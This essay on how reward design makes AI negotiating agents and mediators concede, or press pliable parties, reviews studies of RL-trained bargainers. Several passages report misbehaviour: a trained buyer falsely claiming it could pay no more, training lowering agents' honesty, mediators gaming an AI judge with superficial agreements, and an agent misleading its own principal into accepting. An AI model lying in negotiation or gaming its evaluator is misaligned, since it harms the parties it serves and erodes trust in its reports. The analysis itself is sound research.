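People who earn commissions face a similar choice between pressing the other side and giving away their client's money. An estate agent's commission is nominally a mixed reward because it rises with the price, but most of it comes from selling the house at all. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price of a $300,000 house earns $4,500. Holding out for 3.7% more would bring the client another $11,100 but the agent only $167, which may not seem worth another week of viewings.

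When real estate agents sell their own homes, they keep all the extra money from a higher price. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared these sales with sales agents made for clients. After controlling for the homes' observable characteristics, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Both differences are what one would expect if agents settle too early for clients.

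The comparison is imperfect because agents' homes might have attractions that the data missed, or agents might be more patient sellers than the average client. Prices and dates also can't show what an agent told a client. Levitt and Syverson test the theory that agents use their greater knowledge of the market to convince clients to sell too cheaply and too quickly.

The second case comes from business software, where the reward depends on when a deal closes. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) examines a vendor whose commission rate increased as a salesperson's sales rose within a quarter. Larkin's *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star* describes what is apparently the same vendor and gives an example of such a schedule. A $250,000 sale earns a 2% commission, or $5,000, if it is the salesperson's only sale of the quarter, but 24%, or $60,000, if the salesperson has already sold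 more than $6 million.

Commission depends on the discounted price, so a discount reduces the salesperson's pay, but by much less than closing in the wrong quarter would. Any salesperson at this vendor could take 20% off without asking a manager. On the $250,000 sale, that would cost the vendor $50,000 and cut the commission from $60,000 to $48,000, still almost ten times the commission for selling at full price in an otherwise empty quarter.

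*The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) summarizes Larkin's analysis of almost 8,000 deals that 412 salespeople closed over seven years. The average deal was worth about $350,000, and the average discount was more than 30%. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, then estimated how much extra discount went with closing in the more lucrative quarter. These extra discounts cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. Larkin also checked whether the vendor was deliberately charging different customers different prices, and found that this did not explain the effect.

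*Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013), a blog post about the research, reports that 75% of sales fell on the last day of the quarter and that the discounts cost the vendor about as much as the commissions.

There is some dispute about who was responsible. One reader of Kwak's summary, with 25 years in the industry, blamed managers who push their staff to close every possible deal before the quarter ends, and thought vendors had trained their customers to wait for the bigger discounts at that point. If so, the salespeople's eagerness to close had taught the other side how to bargain with them. Kwak points out that the plan may still have paid for itself if it made salespeople work harder.

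Neither study involves a reward for closing alone, and people have careers and consciences that a model in training lacks. Still, in both studies the people whose pay depended on closing made concessions at someone else's expense, and the buyers, who were supposed to be the ones under pressure, benefited.

### The principal as the pliable party

The definition of pliability can also apply to the agent's own principal, who may well be the most pliable party in the negotiation. Clients often know less about the market than their agent. They hear about the buyer mainly through the agent, and they may want the sale just as much as the agent does. A client who hears that the market is softening may agree to take less, whereas a buyer who feels pushed can go to another seller.

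An agent can get a concession from its own side in two ways. It can use discretion it already has, like a salesperson giving the standard 20% discount, or it can persuade its principal to move the limit, as Levitt and Syverson suspect estate agents do. The second would be a form of targeting if the agent pressed its principal because the principal gave way more easily than the buyer.

In the experiment with Qwen, the models could only use the first way, because their principal was a number in the prompt and could not be persuaded. The second way would also be possible if a developer added a simulated principal for the agent to consult, like the user in Pan and colleagues' bargaining games. A reward for closing deals would then reinforce a message such as "I doubt we'll get a better offer" whenever it led the principal to accept, whether or not it was true. No known experiment has trained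 a negotiator under these conditions.

Employers can protect themselves by limiting what the agent can give away. *Price Delegation and Performance Pay* (Lo, Dessein and colleagues, 2016) studies industrial firms that let salespeople offer discounts up to a maximum. Salespeople who earn a share of revenue have a reason to price too low, and the maximum discount limits how low they can go.

How well this works depends on who can lift the limit. If the two papers by Larkin describe the same vendor, its salespeople could give discounts of up to 20% without approval, yet the average discount was above 30%, so managers must have approved many larger ones. When a customer wanted 30%, the salesperson could try to talk the customer down or ask the manager for the other ten points, and the manager often seems to have been easier to persuade.

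A software agent may have no manager who can approve a larger discount. If its program rejects any discount above 20%, only the customer can concede the other ten points, so the agent again benefits from identifying which customers will yield.

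## Rewards that also pay for better terms

A cap on discounts prevents an agent from giving away more than its principal allows. A developer can instead use the reward to discourage concessions, by adding points for better terms or subtracting them when the agent exceeds the principal's limit. Either way, the agent has more reason to get the counterpart to concede instead.

Ana's bicycle shows how much the extra points matter. Again, the stranger's limit is equally likely to be any amount from $100 to $200, and the agent names one price. Write the price as $100 + $100 × *x*, so that *x* is 0 at Ana's limit and 1 at $200. The agent makes a sale with probability 1 − *x*, and its surplus share averages −*x* ln *x* if failed sales count as zero. Under the mixed reward, with a bonus *c* for closing, the average score is

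*c*(1 − *x*) − *x* ln *x*

This is highest when *x* = exp(−1 − *c*), which gives the following prices:

| Reward | Best asking price | Chance of a sale | Ana's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus reward (*c* = 0) | $137 | 63% | $23 |
| Mixed, *c* = 0.3 | $127 | 73% | $20 |
| Mixed, *c* = 1 | $114 | 86% | $12 |
| Mixed, *c* = 3 | $102 | 98% | $2 |
| Closing reward | $100 | 100% | $0 |

At *c* = 1, closing a deal is worth as much as capturing the whole zone of possible agreement, and the agent still does best to ask for $14 more than Ana's limit. (Even the surplus reward leads to a lower price than the $150 that would suit Ana best, because it scores shares instead of dollars, and a small gain can be a large share when the stranger's limit is low.)

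The surplus term can also make it worth pressing some buyers and not others. Say a buyer's current offer gives the agent 40% of the surplus. Another round of pressure would add 15 points if the buyer is pliable and 2 if the buyer is firm, but it would drive away 2% of pliable buyers and 20% of firm ones. The average scores are:

| | Settle now | Press a pliable buyer | Press a firm buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
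| Closing reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Surplus reward | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

Under the closing reward, the agent should settle with both buyers. Under the surplus reward, it should press the pliable buyer and settle with the firm one, so targeting arises here without a discount budget or a target for the average price. If the agent can't tell the buyers apart and meets equally many of each, it should press everyone, which averages 0.44. A bonus for closing weakens the incentive to press only slowly, and pressing the pliable buyer stays worthwhile until *c* reaches about 7.

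A penalty for breaching Ana's limit is a weaker incentive. Added to a closing reward, it gives the agent a reason to push a low opening bid up to that limit, but no further. Developers can combine the penalty with a surplus term. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), for example, a seller scores −1 for selling below cost and otherwise scores higher the closer the price is to the list price.

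### A buyer that learned to open low

Liu and colleagues used both parts to train their Qwen3-30B buyer. With a budget *B*, a seller's cost *C* and a final price *P*, a deal earns

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

clipped to the range from −1 to 1. When the budget exceeds the cost, this is the buyer's surplus share. When the cost exceeds the budget, both differences are negative, and without the absolute value the buyer would earn points for overpaying. The simulator blocks any sale below the seller's cost, so every deal in such a case scores −1. The buyer also gets −1, and the conversation ends, if it offers more than its budget or breaks the required message format. Leaving without a deal or running out of turns scores 0.

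The buyer trained only through reinforcement learning, with no imitation stage and no penalty for drifting from the original model. In each of 60 iterations, it negotiated over 64 products eight times each, or about 30,700 conversations in total. Each side could send at most six messages per conversation. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the buyer had instructions to get the lowest price it could.

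For the first 12 iterations, the buyer's opening offers fell steeply and its share of the surplus rose. Between iterations 12 and 20, the openings were so low that the seller often refused to deal, conversations grew longer, and the deal rate reached its lowest point. The reward stopped improving because many zero rewards offset a few very good deals. From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer opened slightly higher and the deal rate recovered. The buyer then lowered its openings again, but the deal rate held at about 90%.

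On 128 products held back from training, the buyer's share in closed deals rose from 0.24 to 0.84, and its deal rate rose from 73% to 92%. It exceeded its budget in 0.10% of conversations, down from 10.35%. Its average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting. So a surplus reward can produce an agent that takes much more from its counterpart and still closes more deals than before.

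Liu and colleagues credit the late improvement to increasingly sophisticated persuasion, but the transcripts they print suggest that most of it came from a lower opening offer. As described earlier, the untrained buyer opened at $50 for the $70 product, and the seller countered at $60. The trained buyer opened at $10 for the same product, and the seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. They settled on $30, after the buyer had tried $25 and the seller had briefly gone back up to $35. The buyer closed by saying that it could go no higher, which was false, since its budget was $56. One pair of conversations isn't enough to establish what caused the improvement, but a test in which the buyer sends only prices would show how much the words add.

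The buyer had practised against a seller that conceded a lot when the buyer opened low. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, it closed 75% of its deals, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91%. The trained buyer still earned more on average, 0.41 compared with 0.18. Lewis and colleagues' agent also lost deals when it negotiated with humans in 2017, but there the lost deals hurt its results more.

### Harder pressing or softer sellers

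Liu and colleagues also tested the buyer against three kinds of seller that it had not faced in training. A begging seller pleads sadly for a better price, an insulting one uses threats and abuse, and an unyielding one refuses almost every offer. The table gives average rewards. A budget breach lowers the reward by a whole point, so part of the improvement comes from the buyer no longer overspending. The last column excludes that part.

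| Seller | Untrained | Trained | Gain | Gain without the fall in budget breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.754 | 0.65 |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.712 | 0.64 |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.657 | 0.47 |
| Unyielding | −0.369 | 0.117 | 0.486 | 0.13 |

Training therefore brought in about five times as much from the begging seller as from the unyielding one, once the budget breaches are taken out. (The last column still includes whatever the buyer saved by making fewer formatting errors.)

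An agent that pressed all four sellers equally would produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not by itself show that the agent learned to press weaker sellers harder. GPT-5.4, which did not have this training, also got a much higher reward from the begging seller (0.38) than from the unyielding one (about zero). Its reward against the insulting seller was in between, at 0.13 or 0.23, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right.

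The begging seller isn't especially pliable either. Its instructions are to plead, which puts pressure on the buyer, and all three buyers earned slightly less from it than from the ordinary seller. So the comparison is between an ordinary seller and three that resist in different ways.

The deal rates are a little more informative. The trained buyer closed 77% of its negotiations with the begging seller and 40% with the unyielding one, compared with 89% and 7% for GPT-5.4. So the trained buyer did not simply hold out longer against everyone until they gave in or left. It may have learned to respond to firmness by conceding more to sellers who wouldn't move. Its opening offers and concessions to each kind of seller would show whether it had, but the paper doesn't break them down by seller. Training against a single seller also gave the buyer little practice at telling sellers apart.

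### Who yields to whom without training

Bergemann and colleagues' tournament is better suited to separating strong bargainers from soft counterparts. Five models each bargained as buyer and as seller with every model, including a copy of themselves, over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The researchers gave the models no additional training.

As a seller, o3 took 21 points more of the surplus from Gemini-2.5-Flash than from itself, which looks like evidence that it picks on a weak buyer. However, three of the other four sellers had larger gaps between the same two buyers: 23 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 25 for DeepSeek-V3 and 29 for GPT-4.1. Gemini-2.5-Flash is a soft buyer, whoever is selling. (o3's gap may be smaller partly because a seller with 88% of the surplus has little left to take.)

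The results for buyers are similar. DeepSeek-V3 was the softest seller and o3 the firmest, and every buyer did much better against DeepSeek-V3:

| Buyer | Share taken from DeepSeek-V3 | Share taken from o3 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61.8% | 32.3% | 29.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 58.3% | 28.8% | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.5% | 22.5% | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 19.6% | 27.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.5% | 11.6% | 24.9 |

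o3 does not appear to be unusually good at finding and pressing soft sellers. Its difference is the same as Gemini-2.5-Pro's and less than five points above the weakest buyer's. Most of the variation comes from o3 taking more from everyone and DeepSeek-V3 giving more to everyone.

Bergemann and colleagues describe the most successful strategy as price discrimination, in which a seller uses a series of offers to find out what each buyer will pay. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster. But the seller names its price before the buyer has said anything, so a high opening can't be a response to signs of weakness.

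In the cases without a zone of possible agreement, GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro made a total of 49 sales below their own limits, all to o3. Gemini-2.5-Pro made seven of these sales, and the other two models made the rest.

DeepSeek-V3 sold to o3 at a loss only once in 200 cases, even though it gave o3 more of the surplus than any other seller did. A counterpart can therefore concede a lot within its acceptable price range and still refuse to go beyond its limit, while one that concedes less within that range can be pushed past its limit under enough pressure. A reward that trains an agent to press harder could produce concessions that its counterparts never made before.

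### Training for profit and dishonesty

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a seller learned to push buyers past their limits. A buyer and a seller bargain over groceries such as rice or salt. In each round, both send a short message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The buyer's limit is always above the seller's, so a deal that benefits both is always possible.

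The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as the buyer, as the seller or as both. An agent trained in one role practised against the original model. Its reward was its profit divided by the available surplus, or zero without a deal. The reward had no cap, so a seller that got the buyer to pay more than the buyer's limit scored above 1. The researchers trained each version with GRPO and with CISPO, a related algorithm that handles large updates differently.

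The single-role agents trained knowing the counterpart's limit, while the counterpart didn't know theirs. Training the buyer with either GRPO or CISPO moved prices in its favor by about 45% of the surplus. Training the seller moved prices in the seller's favor by 35% with GRPO and 47% with CISPO. The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, and the buyer went from an average gain of 63% of the surplus to an average loss of 3%.

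This pressure reduced the GRPO seller's deal rate by 13 percentage points and the CISPO seller's by 28. Although the CISPO seller got higher prices, its average gain rose by only 18% of the surplus, compared with 31% for the GRPO seller. When neither side knew the other's limit, both trained sellers earned less than the untrained one.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate how honest the agents were about their own limits, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). Training lowered the buyer's score by about 0.35 and the seller's by 0.44 to 0.72, although no part of the reward scored honesty. The researchers had converted each reward into a rank among attempts at the same case. When they trained the buyer without this ranking, its honesty still fell, by 0.30 with GRPO and 0.18 with CISPO. However, agents may mislead even without such training. Five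 newer models that the researchers tested without further training scored only 1.0 to 1.3 when they knew more than their counterpart.

When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, prices mostly shifted in the seller's favour. The model did not learn to settle on a middle price, even though its practice partner was equally aggressive. It also closed fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of the surplus.

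It is less clear that lying produced the better prices. In one example, the untrained seller and the one trained by self-play both open with bland remarks about finding a fair price. The untrained seller asks for $5.50 and the trained one for $7.00, when the buyer's limit is $6.17. GPT-5.2, the judge, rated the untrained seller's honesty 2 and the trained seller's 0. The paper prints only the opening messages, so the trained seller may have lied later. But GPT-5.2 could see both limits and every price, and may have rated an extreme demand as dishonest even when the words were harmless.

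A stricter test found less effect from training. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) put models in the role of customer-service agents whose employers would rather not pay what they owe. It first checked that the model knew what the customer was entitled to, and counted a lie only if the judge could quote a false statement. Fine-tuning with rewards that favored the business did not clearly raise the rate of lying, while training for honesty lowered it. The two results are compatible because denying a refund that the written policy guarantees is a much plainer lie than implying that $7.00 is a fair price for salt, and a model may avoid one without avoiding the other.

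### Similar rewards, opposite results

The Qwen models in Bergemann and colleagues' training run are the exception, because reinforcement learning undid the firmness they had learned by imitation even though they also earned points for surplus. Besides the work of the two teams already described, *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with only 4 billion parameters to serve its principal's interests. As a buyer, the model opened below its target price 78% of the time, up from 3% before training. In *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a seller trained with a surplus reward learned to match or beat far larger models at capturing surplus.

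These results rule out some easy explanations. The exceptional models weren't too small, since they had 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their practice partner, GPT-4.1, wasn't immovable either: as a seller in the tournament it gave o3 55.5% of the surplus. The remaining differences are in how the teams set up the training:

| | Liu and colleagues | Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Bergemann and colleagues |
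|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation stage first | No | No | Yes |
| Deal beyond the agent's own limit | −1 | Negative, in proportion to the loss | No surplus points |
| Points for orderly behavior | None | None | Up to 1.5 |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | None | 0.001 | 0.05 (8B), 0.005 (14B) |

The lack of a penalty for breaking the agent's limit probably explains why the 8B seller went back to making deals at a loss. It doesn't explain the loss of firmness in ordinary cases, where few deals broke the limit anyway. Liu and colleagues' buyer stopped exceeding its budget within the first few iterations, so the penalty almost never applied after that, yet the buyer's share of the surplus kept rising for dozens more iterations.

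The pull towards the starting model explains the results even less well. Reinforcement learning began from the imitation-trained models, which bargained hard, so a strong pull should have kept them bargaining hard. The pull was also ten times stronger for the 8B model than for the 14B model, yet both ended up close to where they had been before imitation training.

The imitation stage may have mattered because it affected how the agent could then raise its reward. An agent that starts out soft can gain by pressing. The 14B seller closed only half its feasible deals after imitation, so it could gain by giving way, much as Liu and colleagues' buyer did after its deadlock. That buyer became aggressive again, but only after more than 10,000 conversations. Bergemann and colleagues describe their training up to step 58, or about 7,400 conversations at 128 a step, so their seller might have stopped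 at the conciliatory stage. This can't fully explain the results, because the other three combinations of size and role ended up with less surplus than they had after imitation, counting failed deals as zero.

The remaining points were for orderly behavior, and an agent lost all of them if its conversation ran too long. Suppose an agent can settle now for 40% of the surplus or haggle for 60% with a 10% risk of running over. With the 1.5 extra points, settling scores slightly higher than haggling does on average (1.90 versus 1.89), but without them haggling scores higher (0.54 versus 0.40). About 3.2% of conversations ran over at the start of training, and that share fell as the models learned to finish in fewer rounds.

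This seems the most likely cause of the softening, although that depends on how much longer the hard bargainers took, and a model that walked away early enough kept the extra points. If so, a developer can reward an agent for better terms and still get one that settles early, because another part of the score makes long negotiations risky. Repeating the training run with only the overrun rule changed would test this.

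## Mediators, who have nothing of their own to concede

A mediator helps two other parties settle and has no principal whose money it could spend, so any concessions needed for a deal must come from one or both of the parties. Premise 3 therefore holds almost by definition for mediators, though it is doubtful for ordinary negotiators.

A reward for closing deals is also the natural choice for a mediator. The mediator gets no share of the surplus that a developer could score, and rewarding it for increasing one party's share would make it that party's agent.

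### Twelve units and six turns

Suppose two parties are 12 units apart and the mediator has six turns before the session ends. In each turn it can press either the firm party, which concedes 1 unit, or the pliable party, which concedes 4. The mediator earns a reward if the parties reach a deal.

Pressing only the pliable party settles the dispute in three turns. Getting 6 units from each would take 1.5 turns with the pliable party and 6 with the firm one. That makes 7.5 turns, so the session ends without a settlement. If the mediator can only spend whole turns, the most even split it can afford depends on the limit as follows:

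| Turns allowed | Firm party concedes | Pliable party concedes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 |

The relative delay from being even-handed grows with the difference in how quickly the parties concede. If the pliable party yields *k* times as much per turn as the firm one, an equal split takes (*k* + 1)/2 times as long as pressing the pliable party alone. That is 2.5 times as long here and 5.5 times as long if *k* is 10.

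With six turns, the mediator can settle the dispute by taking 8 units from the pliable party and 4 from the firm one, which scores 1, the same as taking all 12 from the pliable party. Training could still favor the more lopsided plan, because it leaves more room for error. If an untrained mediator decides at random whom to press in each turn, it settles the dispute only when it presses the pliable party at least twice. A mediator that picks that party a third of the time averages two such turns but settles only 65% of disputes. At half the time it settles 89%, and at four-fifths 99.8%. The reward therefore pushes the mediator towards the pliable party, strongly at first and then hardly at all. A mediator could instead learn to press that party exactly twice, but its reward would be no higher.

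The mediator can find out which party is more pliable during the negotiation. Pressing each party once yields 5 units of concessions in total, and pressing the party that moved more for two more turns completes the deal.

The pliable party's limit can protect it. If it leaves when pressed for more than 8 units, the only plan that still works is to take 8 from it and 4 from the firm party, which uses all six turns. The strength of this protection depends on what the pliable party could get by leaving.

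An uneven split can be fair, because the 12 units depend on where the two sides started. If the pliable party opened 12 units above any reasonable figure and the firm party opened at a reasonable one, the pliable party should make all the concessions.

### Judges and lawyers who want a settlement

Chinese judges mediate many of the cases they would otherwise decide, and since the early 2000s courts have, on and off, used the share of cases settled this way to measure performance. *When the Cultural Explanation Is Inadequate* (He, 2020) describes divorce cases from a decade of fieldwork in a rural court in Shaanxi. In one, the marriage had failed because of the husband's impotence, and the husband wanted his bride-price back. When the talks stalled, a lay assessor warned the wife's family that they might all be prosecuted for marital fraud. They immediately agreed to return 130,000 yuan, 20,000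 more than the husband had first asked for. According to the paper, the law didn't require them to return any of it, because the wife had lived with him.

In another case, the judge pressed the stronger side. A woman told the judge in private that her father-in-law had tried to rape her. The judge used this as leverage to get more money from the husband's family and did not report it to the police. The father-in-law dominated his household, and until then his side had offered very little. So a judge who wants to close a case may press whichever side has just become easier to move, even if it is the stronger one.

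He blames a patriarchal culture and the need to close cases efficiently without provoking unrest. These motives are hard to separate, and a judge who avoids confronting angry husbands may be thinking more about safety than the settlement rate. Judges can also rule on the case if mediation fails, so their warnings carry more force than an ordinary mediator's.

*The Judge as a Negotiator* (2021) comes closest to describing the targeting of pliable parties. It follows a civil judge in inland China who persuaded or cajoled litigants into settling if they were poor, inexperienced, confused about the law or timid in front of a judge. The same judge often helped along the claims of litigants who could credibly threaten political trouble. These findings come from observing a single judge.

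American evidence is more mixed. James Wall and Suzanne Chan-Serafin had observers follow mediators through 62 civil cases and summarized the results in *Civil Case Mediations Observations and Conclusions* (The Jury Expert, 2009). The mediators, 21 lawyers and eight judges who averaged about 600 past cases each, pressed plaintiffs harder than defendants. Wall and Chan-Serafin describe a cycle in which plaintiffs usually concede more, so mediators come to expect this and press them harder, which brings further concessions.

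A mediator trained on settlements might well fall into the same cycle. But these mediators also pressed anyone who expressed high goals, which looks more like pressure on parties who hold firm. Jeri Kagel, a trial consultant who commented on the research, offered a simpler explanation for the plaintiffs' larger concessions. Plaintiffs usually name the first figure and can start as high as they like, while defendants in effect start at zero, so plaintiffs have further to come down.

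Wall and Chan-Serafin could not detect any effect of the mediators' behavior on whether cases settled, which is the most awkward finding for the argument. In 10 cases the talks stalled immediately for other reasons, and in 17 the parties were heading for an agreement whatever the mediator did. If pressure doesn't produce settlements, a reward for settlements shouldn't reinforce it. But the mediators applied a lot of pressure when the plaintiff had opened with an excessive demand, and those cases often failed to settle, which could easily mask a real effect of pressure. This would be less of a problem when training an AI mediator, since it can try different tactics on the same simulated dispute.

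A high settlement rate can also accompany lopsided concessions. *Inside the Caucus* analyzes more than 400 employment disputes handled by one mediator, who settled over 94% of them. On average, plaintiffs moved much further from their opening figures than defendants did. Kagel's point about openings applies here too. Settlement rates were the same for male and female plaintiffs.

Professional rules treat a mediator's stake in settling as a conflict of interest. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York publishes, forbid mediators from undermining the parties' freedom to decide in order to get "higher settlement rates" or larger fees. California's court rules on alternative dispute resolution ban fees that depend on the outcome. Guidelines from the Hawaii State Judiciary note that virtually every standard to consider such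 fees has disallowed them, but also give the opposing view that a ban stops sophisticated clients from using an arrangement they want. Rewarding an AI mediator for closing deals is effectively a contingent fee, except that the reward shapes the mediator during training, before any client can object.

### An AI mediator trained to settle

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a mediator on a similar reward in *ProMediConv*. They reconstructed dialogues from 972 real Chinese disputes, including ones between neighbors, between relatives, and between employers and workers. In each turn, a small model chose one of 11 strategies, such as citing the law or asking one party to see the other's side, and a separate language model wrote the message. The small model first learned to imitate the strategies in the dialogues, then practised on simulated parties for 1,000 episodes of reinforcement learning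 with REINFORCE. The reward was the average of several judgments by another language model of whether the dispute had worsened, stayed the same, improved or been resolved, so it covered progress as well as settlement.

Reinforcement learning raised the mediator's success rate from 77% to 91% and shortened the average mediation from 11.6 turns to 10.3, but it barely increased how far the parties' attitudes shifted. On Wei and colleagues' four-step scale, which runs from denying all responsibility to accepting the resolution, the average party moved up 0.97 steps before reinforcement learning and 0.99 after it. One untrained model with a more elaborate prompt moved parties 1.09 steps but settled only 77% of cases. Wei and colleagues attribute the trained mediator's smaller shift to a reward that contains no explicit signal about attitudes.

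This is the closest thing to a direct test of the argument for mediators, but it can't settle the question. The attitude score averages over the parties, so a score of 1 could mean that both moved one step or that one moved two steps and the other didn't move. The score also measures changes in attitude rather than concessions of money. The design left the mediator little room to learn to target a particular party, because the trained part chose which strategy to use but not whom to use it on. The simulator labels each party's attitude whenever that party speaks, so one could first check whether training widened the difference between the party that moved most and the one that moved least.

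A mediator can also earn the reward without anyone conceding. Wei and colleagues found mediators reaching superficial agreements that left some claims unaddressed, and say that the models were exploiting the judge's errors. In their example, Mr. Li's cats have injured Mrs. Qiu. Mr. Li accepts only part of the responsibility, and Mrs. Qiu is willing to compromise but wants her costs covered fairly. The mediator, ChatGPT with no training on this reward, announces that both have agreed to compromise. It receives the full reward of 1.0, the same as the trained mediator gets for an agreement that Mr. Li will pay part of the medical costs. Where a program can check that both sides have accepted the same terms, a mediator can't earn the reward this way, and at least one side has to change its position.

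### Agreement and satisfaction

A settlement rate can't show whether the people who gave way were content to do so. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, using simulated parties in disputes based on 330 real civil cases. They gave the parties different styles of handling conflict and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 100. They did not train the mediator.

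| Parties' style | Settled | Consensus | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assigned style | 82% | 71.0 | 54.8 |
| One accommodating | 88% | 71.5 | 54.2 |
| All accommodating | 97% | 75.5 | 53.4 |
| All collaborating | 99% | 76.3 | 61.1 |
| One competing | 29% | 53.3 | 43.2 |

When every party put the others' interests first, nearly all the disputes settled, but satisfaction was slightly lower than among parties with no assigned style. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus. A mediator rewarded for settlements would score almost as well with these parties as with collaborating ones, who were noticeably more satisfied. But a difference of one or two points in satisfaction means little, because the model's ratings agreed only modestly with those of legal experts, who agreed no better with one another.

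The second row is closer to the situation in the argument because it has one pliable party among ordinary ones. Satisfaction barely changes in that row, but the figure is an average across all parties. The pliable party could be much less satisfied without changing the average, if the others were more satisfied.

The last row is a problem for the simple model of 12 units. A single competing party cut settlements from 82% to 29%, so the mediator evidently couldn't get the missing concessions from the others. Either the others had limits of their own or the mediator didn't press them hard enough. A mediator trained on settlements might press them harder. Comparing it with an untrained one on the same cases would be a useful test.

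### Closing the gap with a trade

The main reply to the argument is that a mediator can sometimes close a gap without a net loss to either party. If the two sides care about different things, each can give up what matters less to it. A mediator who knows both sides' priorities is well placed to suggest such a trade.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested whether AI mediators do this. A human seller and an AI buyer argued about a basketball jersey that the buyer believed was the wrong one. They had to settle whether the seller would give a refund, whether each would take down a hostile review of the other, and who would apologize. Each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show which mattered most to them. Each of the 164 disputes had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see the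 two sides' priorities.

The priorities left room for a trade. The buyer put 57 points on a refund and 14 on keeping its review up. The average seller put 39 on avoiding a refund and 30 on getting that review removed. On those two issues alone, two possible deals compare like this:

| Deal | Buyer's points | Seller's points |
|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, review stays up | 42.5 | 19.5 |
| Full refund, review comes down | 57 | 30 |

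Both sides do better with the second deal, even though the buyer gives up the review and the seller gives up the money.

The AI mediator suggested trades at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. It intervened only slightly more often than they did, so most of the difference came from what it proposed. AI mediation seemed to produce higher combined scores than human mediation when the two sides' priorities differed most, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Disputes that ended in a walkout scored zero, so higher scores could also reflect more settlements rather than better ones. Walkouts ended 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

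Hale and Gratch prompted their AI mediator and did not train it on settlements, but their results show that a current model proposes trades. Reinforcement learning could strengthen this behavior if trades led to more settlements.

Whether it would strengthen them depends on how trades compare with pressure. In the earlier example, the parties are 12 units apart. If finding a trade takes two turns and closes 6 units without leaving either side worse off, the mediator can then spend three turns on the firm party and one on the pliable party, get 3 units from each, and settle in six turns. The trade therefore makes an even-handed settlement possible within the limit, but pressing the pliable party alone still settles in three turns. A closing reward scores the two plans the same, and a small penalty for long conversations, like the one Tabacof and Joglekar used, would favor pressing the pliable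 party.

Trades work better than pressure alone when the pliable party won't concede enough. If it stops at 3 units, a mediator relying only on pressure would need to get 9 from the firm party, which is impossible in six turns, while the plan with the trade still works. The joint-gains reply is therefore weaker the more the pliable party is willing to give up.

Trading concessions also requires more than one issue, because two people who disagree only about a sum of money have nothing to exchange. Wall and Chan-Serafin advise parties in complex cases to make offers on several issues at once, so that the mediator can build a package. In some of the employment and contract disputes they observed, the mediators got stuck or impatient and told the parties to just exchange figures. Those mediators obtained few agreements.

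A developer could reward the trades directly. The human mediators in Hale and Gratch's experiment earned a bonus if the parties agreed, ranging from $1.50 to $3.00 depending on how much of the possible joint gain the parties achieved. This mixed reward discourages a mediator from settling for a wasteful deal, but it doesn't depend on how the parties split the gain, and in a dispute over money alone it is only a closing reward.

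Another option is to learn from how the parties felt about the process. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, point out that a facilitator can push a group to a result while some members go unheard. Their AI facilitator wrote and revised its own rulebook using participants' feedback, the outcomes of their discussions and the preferences of a language model checked against human judges. They tested it on 154 groups of three people, whose tasks included dividing real money when members had unequal bargaining power. Compared with earlier groups whose facilitators followed expert-written instructions, participants reported less friction, and members of the same group differed less in how they rated the experience. A mediator that pressured one person would tend to widen that difference, so a developer could add it to a settlement reward as a penalty. The penalty would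 not detect a party who gave away too much but felt fine about it.

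## How common pliable counterparts are and whether the agent can recognise them

A mediator deals with both parties and can compare how much each concedes. A seller's agent usually meets buyers one at a time and doesn't know at first which of them are pliable, so it risks losing a sale when it presses a buyer. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how many buyers are pliable and how many of the others leave when pressed.

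### Opening high with strangers

The seller in the earlier example has a cost of 50. Under pressure, its pliable buyers will pay up to 90 and its firm buyers up to 60. If all of them can afford 90, the zone of possible agreement runs from 50 to 90 for every buyer, and a price of 60 gives the seller a surplus share of 0.25.

The seller can ask everyone for 60, which everyone accepts. Or it can open at 90 and drop to 60 if the buyer refuses. A pliable buyer then pays 90, which is a share of 1. A firm buyer refuses, and with probability *h* leaves before hearing the lower price. If a fraction *q* of buyers are pliable, the average surplus rewards are

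- asking for 60: 0.25
- opening at 90: *q* + 0.25 × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *h*)

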